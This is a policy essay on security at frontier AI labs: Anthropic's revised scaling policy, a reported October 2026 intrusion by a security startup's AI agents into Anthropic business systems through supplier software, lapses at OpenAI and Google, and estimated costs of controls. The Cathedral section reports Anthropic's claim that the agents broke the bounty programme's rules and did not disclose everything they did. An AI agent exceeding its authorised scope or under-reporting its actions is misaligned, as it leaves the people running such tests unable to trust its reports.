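When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought every lab should do. It recommended that the whole industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and referred to RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself kept its ASL-3 protections and set goals that it could later change, including a world-class internal red team by January 2027 and broad security improvements by July 2027.

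Anthropic no longer promised to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could become less safe. Mowshowitz objected that a leading lab should try very hard to do at least what it says everyone needs to do. He also worried that the company would lose the practical ability to pause once it no longer had to be ready to do so.

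Karnofsky argued that the old promise had begun to do harm. Anthropic might have had to stop work if it declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, so it was under great pressure to conclude that the model hadn't. He also thought people worked hardest towards goals that were ambitious but achievable. ASL-3 had been close enough to create urgency. The next level, meant to stop states, was so daunting that staff could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements.

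This is a serious argument against one lab alone promising security that can withstand attacks by states. But it's a weak excuse for gaps in ordinary security, because a lab can review a supplier or check a website's settings without pausing its research.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, a startup called Cathedral showed that Anthropic's defences were uneven. Its AI agents got into some of Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). Cathedral sells AI security tools and was founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. It was taking part in an Anthropic programme that pays researchers to find flaws.

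The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of a Washington Post report, the messages included discussions of advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and basic account records. It said they had not reached its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with its models.

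The two companies gave different accounts of what the intrusion meant:

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The agents found a way in within 12 hours | The researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| Significance | Defences at leading companies lag far behind new methods of attack | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |
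| Conduct | The researchers kept their access to data to a minimum | They broke the programme's rules and didn't disclose everything they had done |

Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. The company told federal officials and switched off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix.

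Both sides had something to gain from their version. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that outside software is a risk for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

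The intrusion fits Karnofsky's worry about neglected basics. Anthropic's own software withstood attack for several days, while the attackers found an easier route through its suppliers. SL2 includes reviewing suppliers' security, which requires little from researchers. But the failed attempts don't show that the weights were safe at SL3, because nobody has reported that Cathedral had the source code and employee credentials that RAND's test requires.

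Suppliers had already caused a security problem in April, when a small group from a private online forum used Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced a limited test of it. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted the company as saying it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems. No one has reported that the group copied the model's weights.

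Anthropic also made its own mistakes that spring when it misconfigured its website software, which revealed information about Mythos early, and accidentally published the source code of its Claude Code programming tool. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites these lapses as signs of poor basic security, yet rates the leading labs at roughly SL3 overall. Anthropic already had some controls beyond SL3, it says, such as allowing only approved programs to run. The assessments Mehta reported, which placed OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3, may describe the same uneven defences, because one weak route can let an attacker bypass several strong controls.

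### Lapses at other labs and what prevention would have cost

OpenAI has had lapses too. In 2023, a hacker broke into its internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In September 2026, researchers found software flaws that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts, Yildirim reported. The following month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

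Google's case involved the theft of AI code. Aschenbrenner described the 2024 arrest of a man accused of taking it in 2022 and 2023. None of these cases involved a known theft of weights, but each exposed something a thief could use or sell.

The table gives a rough price for a control that might have prevented or limited each kind of lapse. It uses the earlier estimates for a lab with 2,000 employees. The choice of controls and the numbers of staff and testers are assumptions.

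| Lapse | Possible control | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's messages | Hardware keys for all staff | $0.2 million |
| Exposed OpenAI accounts | Ten outside testers for a month | $0.5 million |
| Alleged recording device at OpenAI | Monthly sweeps of one site | $0.1 million |
| Theft of Google's code | Insider-threat tools and outside help | $1.0 million |
| Anthropic's publishing mistakes | One person checking releases and website settings | $0.4 million |
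| Intrusions through Anthropic's suppliers | Two more people reviewing suppliers | $0.9 million |

A lab that bought everything in the table would pay about $3 million, or 4 percent of what the baseline costs. None of the controls would take much of a researcher's time.

These prices are for controls chosen with hindsight. Before an attack, a lab doesn't know which supplier or website setting will fail, and it may have thousands of each. The controls also might not have worked. Hardware keys would have protected OpenAI's messages only if the hacker used a stolen login, and a monthly sweep could leave a device undetected for weeks. Breaches also get more attention than the attacks that good security stops, so a list of lapses makes every lab look careless.

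### How well each explanation fits

Lack of money poorly explains security lapses at the large labs. Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $2 trillion at its stock-market debut in November (Matthews, 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*), and most of its known lapses happened between those dates. A company can't spend its market value, but Anthropic also had $131 billion in funds, enough to pay for the baseline hundreds of times over. At OpenAI, about 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion worth of shares in October 2025, which would cover 83 years of the baseline at a 2,000-person lab.

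Outsiders can't compare labs' defences properly, so the evidence doesn't show that richer labs are no safer than poorer ones. Richer labs also attract more attackers and reporters, so they may have more publicly known incidents even if their defences are better. But if money were the main constraint, labs would probably adopt the cheapest controls first.

A general shortage of staff doesn't fit the evidence well either. When Anthropic excluded insiders with access from its security standard in May 2025, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security and related areas, slightly above RAND's minimum for security staff alone. OpenAI found people quickly in August 2026 by reassigning production engineers, according to the Reuters report. Reassigning engineers doesn't supply insider-threat investigators, so hiring is more likely to limit specialist work than the whole programme.

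There is better evidence for friction. Anthropic still had exceptions to its controls when it activated ASL-3, and OpenAI loosened its "tenting" rules after staff complained. We would expect this if researchers' resistance holds a lab back, but a lab installing difficult controls in stages would look much the same at first. Tracking exceptions over time would help distinguish the two. If the number falls steadily, the lab probably just needed more time, but if the same teams keep renewing theirs, friction is the more likely cause.

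Low management priority is a better explanation for the publishing mistakes and the weak supplier checks, which neither friction nor a lack of money can explain. OpenAI and Anthropic both did more for security once management saw it as urgent. OpenAI employees had warned about lapses for years before the company moved its engineers to security work. Anthropic added staff and strengthened protection for its model weights because of a public deadline.

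Anthropic's case also shows that a lab can take security seriously and still choose the wrong security priorities. Its managers cared a great deal about the weights, and the security of less prominent systems may have suffered as a result. Making security a higher priority overall wouldn't necessarily correct that, because someone would still have to decide to shift some attention from output limits to supplier reviews.

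### When a willing lab can't keep up

Rapid growth can keep a lab below the baseline even if its managers are committed and its budget is ample. As an illustration, suppose a lab has 1,000 internal systems, such as databases, research tools and accounts with suppliers, and none meets the baseline. Its engineers can bring 60 systems a month up to standard, but the total number of systems doubles every year.

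| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total systems | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Systems up to standard | 0 | 720 | 1,440 | 2,160 |
| Share up to standard | 0% | 36% | 36% | 27% |

The lab repairs hundreds of systems a year and still falls behind. If it doubled the engineers' output every year as well, the share would reach 63 percent after three years but could never exceed 72 percent. Hiring security engineers at the same rate as the rest of the company isn't enough, because they start with a backlog.

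The lab can keep the backlog from growing by requiring every new system to meet the standard from the start. The engineers then have only the original 1,000 systems to repair, which takes them about 17 months. This rule costs less than hiring ever more engineers, but it would delay new projects whose teams wanted to connect an unapproved tool or supplier. Managers would have to enforce it even when a product was due.

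An outsider can use this to judge whether a lab is unwilling or unable to secure its systems. A lab that applies the baseline to everything new and is steadily working through its old systems is probably doing what it can. If a lab's newest systems have the same gaps as its oldest, it has either chosen not to require the baseline or failed to enforce it. AI agents should make old systems easier to fix, so the backlog should become a weaker excuse.

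RAND's estimate that its urgent measures would take a year looks plausible for a lab that stops adding to its backlog. Anthropic took 20 months to reach a standard narrower than SL3 on insiders, and its workforce roughly tripled in 2024 alone. Its experience doesn't show how quickly a lab could reach SL3 if it grew more slowly or delayed a model.

### Small labs and higher levels

A small lab faces different limits. One with 200 employees would need about $24 million a year and 24 security staff. If it has raised $2 billion and already spends $600 million a year on compute, it can probably afford this, and hiring becomes the bigger problem. If it has raised $50 million, security alone would use that up in about two years, so money is the main limit. Such a lab may also not yet have a model worth protecting at SL3.

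Even a small lab can afford hardware keys, expiring permissions and a single place to store its weights, so its managers can't cite the price of the full baseline as a reason for not having them.

| Lab and goal | Most likely obstacle | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Small lab with little funding, SL3 | Money | Cheap controls now, the rest once it has a valuable model |
| Small lab with ample funding, SL3 | Specialist staff | Early hiring and outside help |
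| Large, rich lab, ordinary security gaps | Priority | A deadline and a manager responsible for each gap |
| Large, rich lab, insiders who work with the weights | Friction and time | Better research interfaces and slower growth in access |
| Any lab, protection against the most capable states | Competition and missing technology | Common rules, government help and new hardware |

Above the baseline, willingness and money are much less likely to be enough. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to resist state-backed thieves within two years unless it paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect was similar. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Aschenbrenner also thought companies would need the government's help. Brundage was more hopeful, provided labs concentrated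 on protecting the weights and didn't try to keep every research idea secret.

Karnofsky doubted that other companies would follow if one paused, because some competitors close behind would see the pause as a chance to catch up. That objection is much weaker for SL3, because a lab can protect itself from criminals at that level without stopping its research.
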